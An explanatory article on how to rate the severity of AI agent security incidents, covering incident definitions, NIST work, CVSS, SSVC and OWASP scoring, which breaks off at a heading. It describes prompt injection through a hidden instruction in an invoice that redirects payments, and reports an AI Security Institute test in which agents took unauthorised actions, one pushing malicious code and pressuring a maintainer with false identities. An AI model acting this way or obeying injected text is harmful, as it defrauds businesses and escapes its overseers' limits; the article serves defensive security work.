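# Rating the severity of AI agent security incidents

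## What an AI agent security incident is and what a severity rating says

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, rather than only replying in text. A tool is software that the model can operate, such as a mailbox or a payment system. An AI agent security incident is an event that targets an agent, or is caused by one, and that has breached or immediately threatened the security of a system or its data. Organisations that handle such incidents usually give each one a severity rating, which records how bad the consequences are or could be. The rating is often one of four bands: low, medium, high or critical. Conventional software security has long used such ratings, but they are harder to assign to agent incidents because an agent works through accounts that people have lent it, often in several systems at once, and may act without anyone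 approving each step.

Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* describes an agent in a company's finance department that reconciles invoices, summarises vendor contracts and flags unusual payments. The employee who set it up leaves and nobody withdraws its access, so it keeps reading vendors' bank details, contract terms and internal approval notes even though its ownership and purpose have changed. Nothing looks suspicious because every request carries a valid token. In the scenario, the chief executive asks the security team whether money moved, whether financial data got out, who owned the agent and why it had so much access.

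The rating depends on the answers. "Critical" would be hard to defend if the agent could only read data and nothing left the company, but "medium" would be far too low if a thief had used the agent to change bank details and redirect a month of payments. Help Net Security adds questions the chief executive did not ask: whether outsiders can interact with the agent, how long its credentials last, and which other systems it could affect.

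A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves to a computer system that a request comes from someone entitled to make it. The invoice agent held an OAuth grant, a standing permission that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf. Security specialists sort possible damage by three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity means that nobody alters data or systems without authority, and availability means that data and systems work when people need them. The invoice agent put confidentiality at risk. If it had also had permission to edit or delete, it would have put integrity and availability at risk too. One way to exploit such an agent is prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. For example, an attacker might try to make the agent replace the account number on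 file by hiding an instruction in a vendor's invoice.

### Vulnerability, incident and near miss

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The company in the example had one as soon as it issued access with no end date. An incident is something that has happened, and the usual American definition comes from a 2014 federal statute. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide for response teams, gives this definition after defining two related terms. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login. An adverse event is an event with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. A cybersecurity incident either "actually or imminently jeopardizes,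 without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy.

The invoice agent fits the first half of that definition badly because the company had granted the access, the token was valid, and the authority arguably never lapsed. It fits the second half more easily, but only if the company has a rule that access ends when its purpose ends. Given the same facts, a company without such a rule might not record an incident.

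Other bodies define an incident differently. Verizon's annual report on data breaches, as quoted in IANS Research's *Tailor Your Definition of ‘Incident’ to Your Organization* (2023), counts an event as an incident if it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party, not just potentially exposed. Financial bodies put more weight on disrupted services. IANS Research attributes these differences to what each organisation values. Zeltser, in *When Does a Suspicious Event Qualify as a Security Incident?*, advises each organisation to set its own threshold according to its staff, budget and appetite for risk.

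A near miss is an event that crossed a security boundary but caused no known harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The article also notes that the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the count doesn't show how often ordinary products would fail.

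Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* presents a draft international standard that defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", which includes near misses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US agencies defined "control incidents" in October 2026 as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach their task or oversight limits and that neither operator nor attacker instructed. The agencies reserve "near-miss" for events that did not become incidents. Two organisations using different definitions could therefore publish very different incident counts from identical logs.

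### Severity, likelihood and priority

Severity is how serious an incident's consequences are, and likelihood is the chance that those consequences occur. Priority is the order in which an organisation deals with its problems. It depends on severity, likelihood and practical factors such as how long a repair takes and what else is waiting.

Suppose a company finds flaws in two of its AI agents. A hidden instruction in a document could make its invoice agent replace a vendor's bank details, and the next payment run would send $2 million to a thief. But this agent reads only documents that two accountants write themselves, and the company will shut it down on Friday. The second flaw is in a support agent on the public website, which shows customers one another's order histories if they phrase a request in a certain way. Customers have already noticed. If the chance of the theft before Friday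 is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $20. If the support agent discloses 50 histories a day and each costs the company $200 to put right, the company loses $10,000 a day. (All these figures are invented.) The team should fix the support agent first but still record the invoice flaw as critical, because a successful theft would cost $2 million. If the company then postpones the shutdown and lets vendors email documents straight to the invoice agent, the flaw's priority rises but its severity doesn't change.

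The weak point in that arithmetic is the one-in-100,000 figure. Nobody has a long record of how often agents fail in a given way, and incident reports alone don't provide one. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) compares the problem to road safety, where a crash count means little until it is divided by the miles driven. For most agents, no one publishes a usage figure comparable to miles driven. Ratings of severity alone are popular partly because a team can often work out what an agent could have destroyed well before it can estimate the odds.

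Practical advice tends to blend the three ideas. Help Net Security recommends starting with agents that combine sensitive data, broad permissions, external exposure, long-lived credentials and unclear ownership. Sensitive data and broad permissions affect severity, while external exposure mostly affects likelihood. An old credential with no owner affects both, because it gives an attacker more time and leaves no one to notice. This is a sensible way to decide which agents to fix first, but a poor way to rate severity, because an agent able to empty the company's accounts would rank lower just for being hard to reach.

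The bands are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. The step from low to medium need not equal the step from high to critical. Averages of severity are therefore unreliable, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the bands are numbered from 1 for low to 4 for critical, a month with one critical and one low incident averages 2.5, and so does a month with one high and one medium. If critical is numbered 10 instead, the order is the same but the averages become 5.5 and 2.5, so the averages can't be used to judge which month was worse. It is safe to count the incidents in each band or to report the worst one.

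### What a rating decides, and for whom

Teams commonly use a severity rating to decide whom to wake, how soon work must start, whom to tell outside the company and which repair to make first, though the details vary. CyberSecTools' *Adversarial Incidents* describes a commercial incident register with a scale from SEV-1 (critical) to SEV-5 (informational). The level helps determine how far staff escalate an incident and whom the software alerts. The register can also alert the data protection officer whenever an incident involves disclosure of data, whatever its severity.

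Reporting an incident to outsiders follows a different timeline from containing the damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates the two in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Response begins as soon as someone identifies an incident, while reporting is a formal notice to an authority, within a set window, that a qualifying incident has occurred. The forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in longer deadlines, but the difficulty is real. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, told a NIST workshop that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. The first rating therefore has to rest on what the agent could have done, and the team should expect to revise it.

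Rating an incident too low can let a theft continue while the ticket waits, and rating it too high can lead staff to waste time or shut down more than they need to. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that responders who cannot see why an AI system acted as it did may fail to grasp the scope of an incident and suspend whole systems.

Different people can also rate the same event differently without any of them being wrong. Suppose the bank details that the invoice agent could access did leak. The agent's developer may find that its software worked as the customer configured it, and record a minor issue or none. The company that deployed the agent has lost control of confidential data but has lost no money, and might rate the leak medium. For a small vendor whose account details a fraudster now has, the leak may be the worst event of the year.

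The exposure of users' keys at OpenCode in October 2026 shows how far apart views of an incident's severity can be. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that keys to outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked, and said 1.4% of users were affected. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only account holders could cancel their keys, through the provider that had issued them, and they might not know of the leak. These details come from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of a sponsored article, and the losses are the users' own claims. The 1.4% share and the $1,700 loss can both be accurate, but they would support different severity bands.

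Outsiders also depend on when the developer chooses to notify them. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga writes that OpenAI's agents breached a government system in Australia and that OpenAI notified the country 84 days later. He has security services to sell, but a victim cannot rate an incident it has not heard of, and until it hears, the developer's rating is the only one.

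### NIST and the missing definition

Rating severity requires some agreement on what counts as an incident, and for AI there is little. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told clients in February that no definition of an AI incident was widely accepted and that no authoritative government body had issued one. The Future Society (2026), a policy non-profit, listed "inconsistent and unclear" definitions first among the findings of its Athens roundtable. NIST took up the problem at a workshop on 14 May 2026, after the US government's AI Action Plan directed it to bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams.

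*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes two categories. An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on an AI system, such as prompt injection, model theft or poisoning of training data. The paper's working definition of this category comes from a playbook by a US government and industry partnership. It repeats the first half of the statutory definition and extends it to AI systems and whatever those systems enable or create. In an "AI-induced incident", the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm by some route other than a compromise of security. This category includes criminal misuse, hallucinations and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

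The invoice agent fits neither category well. Nobody attacked it, so it is an awkward fit for the category "AI under attack". It endangered confidentiality, which is a security property, and caused no known harm, so it does not fit the second category either. The working definition for attacks also omits the statute's clause about violations of policy, the part most likely to cover the invoice agent. A successful prompt injection can fit both categories. If a hidden instruction makes an agent pay a thief, the cause belongs in the first category, while most of the harm looks like the second.

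Other speakers also discussed what counts as a security incident. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, said AI can be an incident's target, a deceiver (as when an attacker uses it for better phishing) or a force multiplier for either side. He marked the target role as meeting the working definition and the deceiver role as outside it. McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, counts some misuse as a security incident, such as when a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve. The word "incident" was chosen for the database in 2018 because "accident" excluded intended harm and "vulnerability" did not refer to an event. He advised the workshop to specify a security, safety or misuse incident each time instead of using "incident" alone.

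Raunak and Cihon also asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. Two industry speakers, whose abstracts appear in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, thought most of it would still apply. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services called the work the same planning cycle applied to new assets. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the cycle holds, but argued that agents strain each phase of it and that containment has to be based on what an agent has authority to do, not on which part of the network it sits in. The invoice agent example supports his argument, since unplugging a server would have achieved little when the access lay in the OAuth grant.

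NIST later published a summary of the workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. They discussed the need for consistent terms in classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency now plans to revise its incident response guide and largely keep the May division. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, and a separate document would cover highly capable agents that stray outside their task during training and evaluation. NIST has set no deadlines for any of them.

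## How software vulnerabilities are scored: CVSS and SSVC

Software vulnerabilities, unlike AI incidents, have had a common severity scale for two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts a structured description of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. A US government advisory council presented it in 2004, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, has maintained it since 2005. Version 3.1 dates from 2019 and version 4.0 from November 2023. Many published scores still use 3.1, so a team that rates flaws in agents will encounter both.

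CVSS scores can have direct commercial effects. According to FIRST's user guide, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1*, the payment card industry added CVSS to its security standard in 2007, and to comply, merchants had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

CVSS rates vulnerabilities, not incidents. For the invoice agent, it can describe what a hidden instruction in a vendor's document would let an attacker do, but it has no field for how much money the attacker took.

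### The base metrics

The core of CVSS is the base score, which describes the flaw itself, regardless of who uses the software. In version 3.1, an analyst rates the flaw on eight metrics, choosing a value for each from a short list. Every value except those for scope has a numerical weight. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a NIST study by Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), lists these weights.

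| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack works at will or needs preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for low and high if scope changes) |
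| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses into a system under another security authority | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 (for each property) |

The first four are the exploitability metrics, which describe how easy the attack is. The last row holds the three impact metrics.

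"Privileges required" refers to the access an attacker must hold before the attack, which is easy to confuse with the agent's own permissions. Someone who emails a poisoned invoice needs no account, so the value is "none" however broad the agent's permissions are. The agent's permissions count under impact, because they determine what the attacker can read, change or shut down.

Stealing one administrator password is enough for a "high" impact, even without total loss, because the consequences are direct and serious. Analysts count only what the attacker gains from the flaw. If an attacker could already read a set of files and the flaw lets them write to them too, there is an integrity impact, but the confidentiality impact is "none".

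### Computing a score by hand

The formula for version 3.1 appears in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. When scope is unchanged, the calculation has four steps:

- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × combined loss
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
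- Base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth

A flaw with no impact scores 0. When scope changes, impact becomes 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵, and the formula multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before applying the cap.

In an example from FIRST, a remote attacker with no account sends a crafted request to a web server, which replies with the administrator's password in plain text. The attack vector is network, complexity is low, and the attack needs no privileges or user interaction. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. The attack affects only confidentiality, so the combined loss is 0.56 and impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.595. Exploitability and impact add up to 7.482, which rounds up to a score of 7.5.

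In one example, FIRST scores a stolen administrator password as damaging only confidentiality, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach a login prompt and should count only outcomes the attacker can confidently be expected to achieve. In a companion example, a user already logged in to the machine obtains the same password and can use it immediately, so all three impacts are high. The score is 7.8, even though fewer people could carry out the attack.

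Each additional property affected adds less to the combined loss. With the web server's exploitability, the score is 7.5 for one high impact, 9.1 for two and 9.8 for three. A flaw that damages only one property scores at most 7.5, or 8.6 if scope changes, so it cannot reach the critical band, which starts at 9.0. A flaw that let an agent disclose every customer record a company holds, but not alter or delete any, would therefore be rated high at most.

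Analysts can agree on what an attacker could do to the invoice agent and still score the vulnerability differently. Suppose the agent reads emailed documents and can edit vendors' bank details, so a hidden instruction could make it replace an account number. If the analyst treats this as a network attack that damages integrity only, the score is 7.5. But FIRST advises analysts to rate flaws in document-reading software as local, however the document arrives, because the attack doesn't depend on the network. If an agent reading an invoice counts as document-reading software, exploitability falls to 2.515 and the score to 6.2, which is medium. A third analyst might keep the network value but decide that the payment ledger is under a separate security authority from the agent, which changes the scope and raises the score to 8.6.

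### Threat, environment and bands

The CVSS base score is meant to be the same for everyone. Two optional groups of metrics adjust it for current conditions and for the organisation using the software.

Version 3.1 calls the group that changes over time "temporal" and multiplies the base score by factors for the maturity of exploit code, the availability of a fix and the reliability of the report. Version 4.0 renames the group "threat" and reduces it to exploit maturity, which has three defined values. "Attacked" means that someone has reported an attack or that tools to simplify one exist. "Proof-of-concept" means that exploit code is public but nobody has reported its use, and "unreported" means that the analyst knows of no public exploit code or reported attacks. Leaving the metric blank gives the same result as "attacked", so in version 4.0 information about threats can only lower a score.

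The environmental metrics let an organisation that uses the software replace base values with ones that fit its own systems and state how much it depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability. These changes can raise or lower the score. If a company has restricted the invoice agent's account so that it can edit only vendors' contact details, its analyst could reduce the integrity impact from high to low, which would lower the version 3.1 score from 7.5 to 5.3.

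Both versions use the same bands: none at 0, low from 0.1 to 3.9, medium from 4.0 to 6.9, high from 7.0 to 8.9, and critical from 9.0 to 10. FIRST makes the labels optional. In its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), it also asks publishers to show which groups of metrics they used to calculate a score. CVSS-B marks a base score alone, and CVSS-BTE marks one that also includes threat and environmental metrics.

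Vendors and public databases usually supply only the base score, since they don't know how each customer has set up the software. NVD offers a calculator that customers can use to add the rest. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that they do so, and proposes adding the information in stages. This step is hard to omit for agents, because the same agent software may have access to a test calendar in one company and to payroll in another.

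### What version 4.0 changed

CVSS 4.0 divides user interaction into "passive" and "active", which suits agents better than the old yes-or-no choice. Passive interaction is involuntary, such as opening a web page that someone has tampered with. Active interaction is a conscious step, such as accepting a security warning. An attack on an invoice agent that works through its inbox overnight would need no interaction. If an employee has to ask the agent for a summary of the inbox, the interaction is probably passive. If the employee must approve the new bank details on screen, it is active.

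Attack complexity now covers only deliberate defences, such as a secret key the attacker must first obtain. A new metric, "attack requirements", covers other conditions of the deployment that an attack depends on, such as a race condition, where the attack works only if two operations happen in the right order.

Two careful analysts could score the same attack on a language model differently, because neither Attack Complexity nor Attack Requirements in CVSS clearly covers the model's unpredictability. A hidden instruction might succeed in one attempt out of ten because the model doesn't respond the same way each time. FIRST excludes the number of attempts from Attack Complexity, yet defines low complexity as an attack with repeatable success. Attack Requirements allows for attacks that need several tries, but only when the cause is how or where the software is running.

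#### The vulnerable system and everything beyond it

The most useful change for agents in CVSS 4.0 is the removal of the scope metric. Version 3.1 has one set of impact metrics and uses scope to indicate whether damage spreads to another system. Version 4.0 has two sets of impact metrics. One records loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the system with the flaw (the "vulnerable system"), and the other records the same losses in any "subsequent systems" that the attack reaches.

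To apply this, the analyst has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST treats a system as computing logic with a coherent function and its own security policies. A system that serves only one other system counts as part of it, as in FIRST's example of a database used solely by a smart speaker. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent's private memory would be part of the agent, while the company's payment ledger, which accountants also use, would be a subsequent system.

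Much of the damage an agent could cause is to other systems. A hijacked invoice agent may lose only a few notes from its memory, while the ledger sends a month of payments to a thief. In CVSS version 4.0, an analyst can record a low integrity impact on the agent and a high one on the ledger. Version 3.1 has only one integrity value, so a rating of "high" does not show which system was harmed.

The new set still gives all subsequent systems a combined rating. If an agent can alter records in a payment ledger, the integrity impact on subsequent systems is high. If it can also alter a code repository, a customer database and the building's door controls, the rating is still high. The score doesn't show how many systems an attacker could reach, which is often the biggest worry for a company with a widely connected agent.

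The base score also depends on how customers connect the product to other systems, which the person assigning the score can't see. FIRST asks vendors to assume the reasonable worst case across customers' deployments. An agent vendor would have to guess whether a typical customer connects the product to a payment system. Customers would then have to correct that guess with environmental metrics, which also let them record foreseeable injury to people at a level above "high".

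#### From an equation to a ranked table

Version 4.0 drops the 3.1 formula. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of base, threat and environmental values into 270 sets of similar severity, called MacroVectors. Experts compared examples from the sets, and the group used these comparisons to rank the sets from least to most severe. To stay compatible with version 3, the group also asked experts where the boundaries between severity bands should fall. It spread the sets across the scores available within each band.

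A lookup table gives the score for the most severe combination in each set. Milder combinations in the same set score slightly lower, in proportion to how far they fall below the most severe one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the table gives 8.0 for a set and 7.0 for the next set down in one of the calculation's five groups of metrics. If a flaw is halfway down the set in that group, the group contributes a reduction of 0.5. Suppose the other four contribute nothing. If every group has a lower set to compare with, the average reduction is 0.1, and the flaw scores 7.9.

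The grouping matters for agents because all combinations with at least one high impact on subsequent systems share a level, unless an analyst has recorded danger to people. A vulnerability that let an attacker read, alter and shut down the ledger would fall in the same set as one that only let the attacker alter it, if the other metrics matched. Only the small adjustment within the set would separate their scores.

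### Arithmetic on ranks

A basic weakness of the version 3 formula is that it treats ordinal values as measurements. Metric values such as "low" and "high" only have an order, like the severity bands, but the formula assigns them numbers and multiplies those numbers as though 0.85 and 0.62 were lengths or weights. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021), which Mell and colleagues discuss, makes this objection. It compares the method to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6", and found no published justification for the numbers or the equation.

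The formula has produced at least one plainly wrong result. FIRST describes a vulnerability whose environmental score in version 3.0 fell from 5.6 to 5.5 when an analyst raised the confidentiality impact from low to high. The score fell because the term raised to the 15th power grew faster at high values than the term it was subtracted from. Version 3.1 fixed the problem by adding a constant and reducing the exponent to 13 in the environmental formula, but it left the exponent in the base formula at 15.

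Mell and colleagues accept that this kind of arithmetic is usually invalid, but they defend the formula by pointing to how it was made. In 2014 and 2015, FIRST's experts sorted real vulnerabilities into five levels of severity and hired mathematicians to find an equation that would reproduce their judgement. On this view, the constants don't need to mean anything individually as long as the formula ranks vulnerabilities in the right order.

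The NIST team then tested the order by having its 12 experts compare pairs of flaw descriptions, drawn from 66 combinations of metric values that covered 90% of the vulnerabilities in the national database. The team merged the experts' rankings with a voting procedure and looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that agreed with the merged ranking. The official scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 combinations was in the wrong severity band. Its official score was 6.8, but the experts' ranking implied 7.2.

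This is good evidence that the equation reproduces its makers' opinion, but weak evidence that their opinion matches real harm, because all the experts belonged to the group that maintains CVSS and nobody compared the scores with actual losses. The study also left 2,430 combinations untested. Its defence of the arithmetic holds only if people use scores to rank flaws. A security team that averages CVSS scores across its agents, or treats an 8 as twice as bad as a 4, makes the mistake the critics describe.

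CVSS version 4.0 addresses part of the objection by starting from experts' rankings instead of multiplying weights for individual metrics. Its final scores are still positions in a ranking, written as decimals.

### How far raters and models agree

The NIST experts had an easier task than most analysts because they judged which of the completed descriptions was worse and didn't have to decide whether a particular attack counted as network or local. Much of the disagreement arises when analysts make those earlier classifications. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wunder and others in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. The attack vector and privileges required metrics caused particular trouble.

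The 68% figure concerns people disagreeing with their own earlier ratings, so differences in training or employer can't explain it. It doesn't measure how large the changes were. Some may have moved a score by only a few tenths within a severity band, but a single change of attack vector lowered the invoice agent's score from 7.5 to 6.2. Agents are likely to make attack vector harder to rate because they fetch documents, emails and web pages themselves, which blurs the usual distinction between an attack over the network and a file opened on a computer.

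Jafarikhah and colleagues asked whether language models could take over scoring vulnerabilities. In 2024 the national database published 40,009 entries from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), over 38% more than the year before. Its staff of 21 had a large backlog, and by the middle of the year they had analysed fewer than a tenth of the 12,700 entries received since February.

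The team gave six models two worked examples and the text descriptions of more than 31,000 CVE entries, and asked them to choose a value for each of the eight CVSS version 3.1 base metrics. The team withheld the CVE numbers because models that saw them looked up the published answer instead of working it out. The team compared each choice with the published one. The baseline was the accuracy of always choosing the most common value.

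| Metric | Baseline | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.65% | 89.42% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| User interaction | 63.26% | 88.95% (GPT-5) |
| Attack complexity | 83.85% | 84.66% (GPT-5) |
| Integrity | 37.30% | 78.10% (GPT-5) |
| Scope | 67.84% | 76.68% (GPT-5) |
| Confidentiality | 45.36% | 76.05% (GPT-5) |
| Privileges required | 49.51% | 71.61% (GPT-5) |
| Availability | 39.65% | 67.95% (GPT-5) |

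GPT-5 had the best overall result, with an average accuracy of 78.99% per metric against a baseline of 57.40%. A correct score generally requires all eight metrics to be right. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of entries. Errors probably cluster in the harder entries, so the true share may well be higher, but many of the resulting scores would still differ from the official ones.

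The models often failed on the same entries. All six gave the wrong availability impact for 28.7% of entries. When the team trained classifiers to combine the six models' answers, the largest gain on any metric was 3.08 percentage points. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame the descriptions, which have a median length of 271 characters and often omit details such as the privileges an attacker needs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but no model can reliably supply a fact the description leaves out.

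The team treated the official scores as correct, but human raters often change their minds, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable judgements. A company rating its own agents could give a model more than 271 characters of information, including the agent's permissions and the tools it can use.

### Severity, risk and OWASP's alternative

FIRST answers much of the criticism by saying that people misuse the base score. In the 3.1 guide, FIRST states that CVSS measures severity and that people should not use it alone to assess risk. In version 4.0, FIRST lists factors it leaves to other methods, including the number of customers affected, the money lost in a breach, regulatory requirements and damage to reputation. An executive asking about the invoice agent would probably ask about these factors first.

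The reply is fair to users who patch in order of base score alone. But the base score also reflects likelihood, not just consequences. If an attacker can take complete control of a system over the internet, with no account and no help from a user, version 3.1 gives the vulnerability a 9.8. If the same attack requires physical access, the score falls to 6.8, although the damage is identical. FIRST justifies the difference on the grounds that more people can attack over a network, which is a point about likelihood. A company that wants to know only how bad a hijacked agent could be should read the impact metrics separately.

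The risk rating method from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, explicitly includes likelihood. An analyst scores a list of factors from 0 to 9. Likelihood factors include the attacker's motive and how easily someone could discover the flaw, and impact factors include financial damage and privacy violations. The analyst averages each group and converts each average to low, medium or high, with high starting at 6. A flaw is critical if both are high. Because the method averages ordinal values, the objection to arithmetic on ranks applies here too.

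The choice of method matters when rating whole classes of attack on language models. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, grouped the threats by confidentiality, integrity and availability, and assigned each a severity level. Under CVSS 3.1, a threat that harms only one of those three properties cannot be critical, however easy or common the attack. OWASP's method can rate the same threat critical if its average likelihood and impact scores both reach 6. A table rated with OWASP's method could therefore contain several critical threats where a CVSS table had none, even if the raters agreed about the attacks.

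It is also difficult to give a class of attack a CVSS score, because FIRST designed the system for individual vulnerabilities. "Prompt injection" has no fixed impact until someone specifies the agent and what it can do, since it may produce a rude summary in one product and a fraudulent payment in another. OWASP has since developed AIVSS, a separate score for agents that starts with a CVSS score and increases it based on the agent's capabilities.

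### SSVC: from a score to an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) assigns each vulnerability an action instead of a numerical score. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, several of whom also wrote the 2021 critique of CVSS, published it in 2019. An analyst answers a short series of questions arranged in a decision tree, and the combination of answers determines the action. Different organisations can use different trees, because a company that writes software makes different decisions from one that runs it.

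The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a tree with four questions and 36 possible combinations of answers. Suppose that the invoice agent can edit bank details and accepts emailed documents, and that criminals have begun to send poisoned invoices to companies using the same product. One path through the tree runs as follows:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw? The choices are none, public proof of concept and active. Criminals are already using it, so the answer is active.
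2. Can an attacker automate the attack? CVSS 4.0 has an optional metric with the same name, and FIRST defines it as reliably automating every step from finding targets to exploiting them. A script could email the invoice to thousands of companies, so the answer is yes.
3. Is the technical impact partial or total? The hidden instruction gives the attacker control over what the agent does, so the answer is total.
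4. How much would the organisation's mission and the public's well-being suffer? The choices are low, medium and high. The company can't operate if its payments go to thieves, so the answer is high.

This path ends in "Act", the most urgent of four outcomes. CISA then expects leaders to get involved and the organisation to fix the flaw as soon as possible. For "Track", the least urgent, the normal update schedule is enough. "Track*" calls for closer monitoring, and "Attend" for a fix sooner than usual.

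SSVC never turns answers into numbers, so it avoids arithmetic on ranks, and anyone who disagrees with the outcome can see which answer produced it. But the answers still need judgement. An analyst who considers the agent's control over a single ledger "partial" would follow a different branch, and raters who can't agree on an attack vector may not agree on this either. SSVC also produces a priority rather than a severity rating.

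## How incidents that have happened are graded

Suppose two companies run the same invoice agent and attackers hijack both with the same hidden instruction. One company notices after the agent has changed a single vendor's bank details, and the other notices after a month of payments has gone to a thief. The flaw has the same CVSS base score at both companies, but the second incident is much more severe. Some incidents involve no software flaw to score, such as when an employee misuses an agent's legitimate access.

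Even in 2007, before AI agents, scoring vulnerabilities received far more attention than rating incidents. That year, TaoSecurity's blog post *Incident Severity Ratings* proposed eleven factors for rating intrusions, including how much control the intruder had over a machine, whether that control would persist and what else the machine could reach.

Someone grading an incident has evidence that a person rating a flaw lacks, such as logs, altered records and complaints from victims. An early grade is still only an estimate, because the evidence is usually incomplete at first and can mislead. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) warns that a crashed server or a modified file may have an innocent cause. Investigators may also find an attack in one log but need another to learn whether it succeeded.

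### NIST's three questions

The 2012 guide, also known as SP 800-61 revision 2, grades an incident by asking three questions and offers sample answers to each.

| Question | Sample answers |
|---|---|
| Functional impact: can the organisation still provide its services? | None. Low: all critical services still run, but less efficiently. Medium: some users have lost a critical service. High: no users can get some critical services. |
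| Information impact: what happened to the data? | None. Privacy breach: someone accessed or took sensitive personal data. Proprietary breach: the same for confidential business data. Integrity loss: someone changed or deleted sensitive or proprietary data. More than one can apply. |
| Recoverability: what will recovery take? | Regular: a predictable time with existing resources. Supplemented: a predictable time with extra resources. Extended: an unpredictable time, with outside help. Not recoverable: for example, sensitive data is already public. |

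Functional and information impact together make up the "business impact", and recoverability affects how the team can usefully respond. NIST doesn't turn the answers into a score. An incident that has stopped an important service but is easy to fix is an ideal candidate for immediate action. If an attacker has already published gigabytes of sensitive data, the team can't quickly repair the damage and may hand part of the work to a group that warns the people affected and plans how to prevent another breach.

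Functional impact includes what is likely to happen if nobody contains the incident. This matters for an agent that runs unattended, because one that has altered a single record by nine o'clock could alter hundreds by noon.

Nelson and colleagues replaced the guide with revision 3 in April 2025. Revision 3 has no tables of answers, because NIST concluded that response methods change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static document to cover. NIST now tells each organisation to choose its own risk factors and gives six examples: the importance of the affected asset, functional impact, impact on data, the stage the activity has reached, the type of attacker, and recoverability. The three old questions remain, but without defined answers. Two companies could follow revision 3 and produce grades that nobody can compare, so a company without its own scale may still find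 the 2012 tables useful.

Revision 3 gives more guidance on revising a grade. A team quickly estimates severity when a report arrives, then reviews the incident in more detail and keeps refining its estimate of the impact and scope. Nelson and colleagues note that in 2012 most incidents were over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They also warn that a team may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere if it looks for signs of compromise only on the assets it knows were targets. For a hijacked agent, this means checking every other agent that read the same document or uses the same credential.

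### CISA's scoring system

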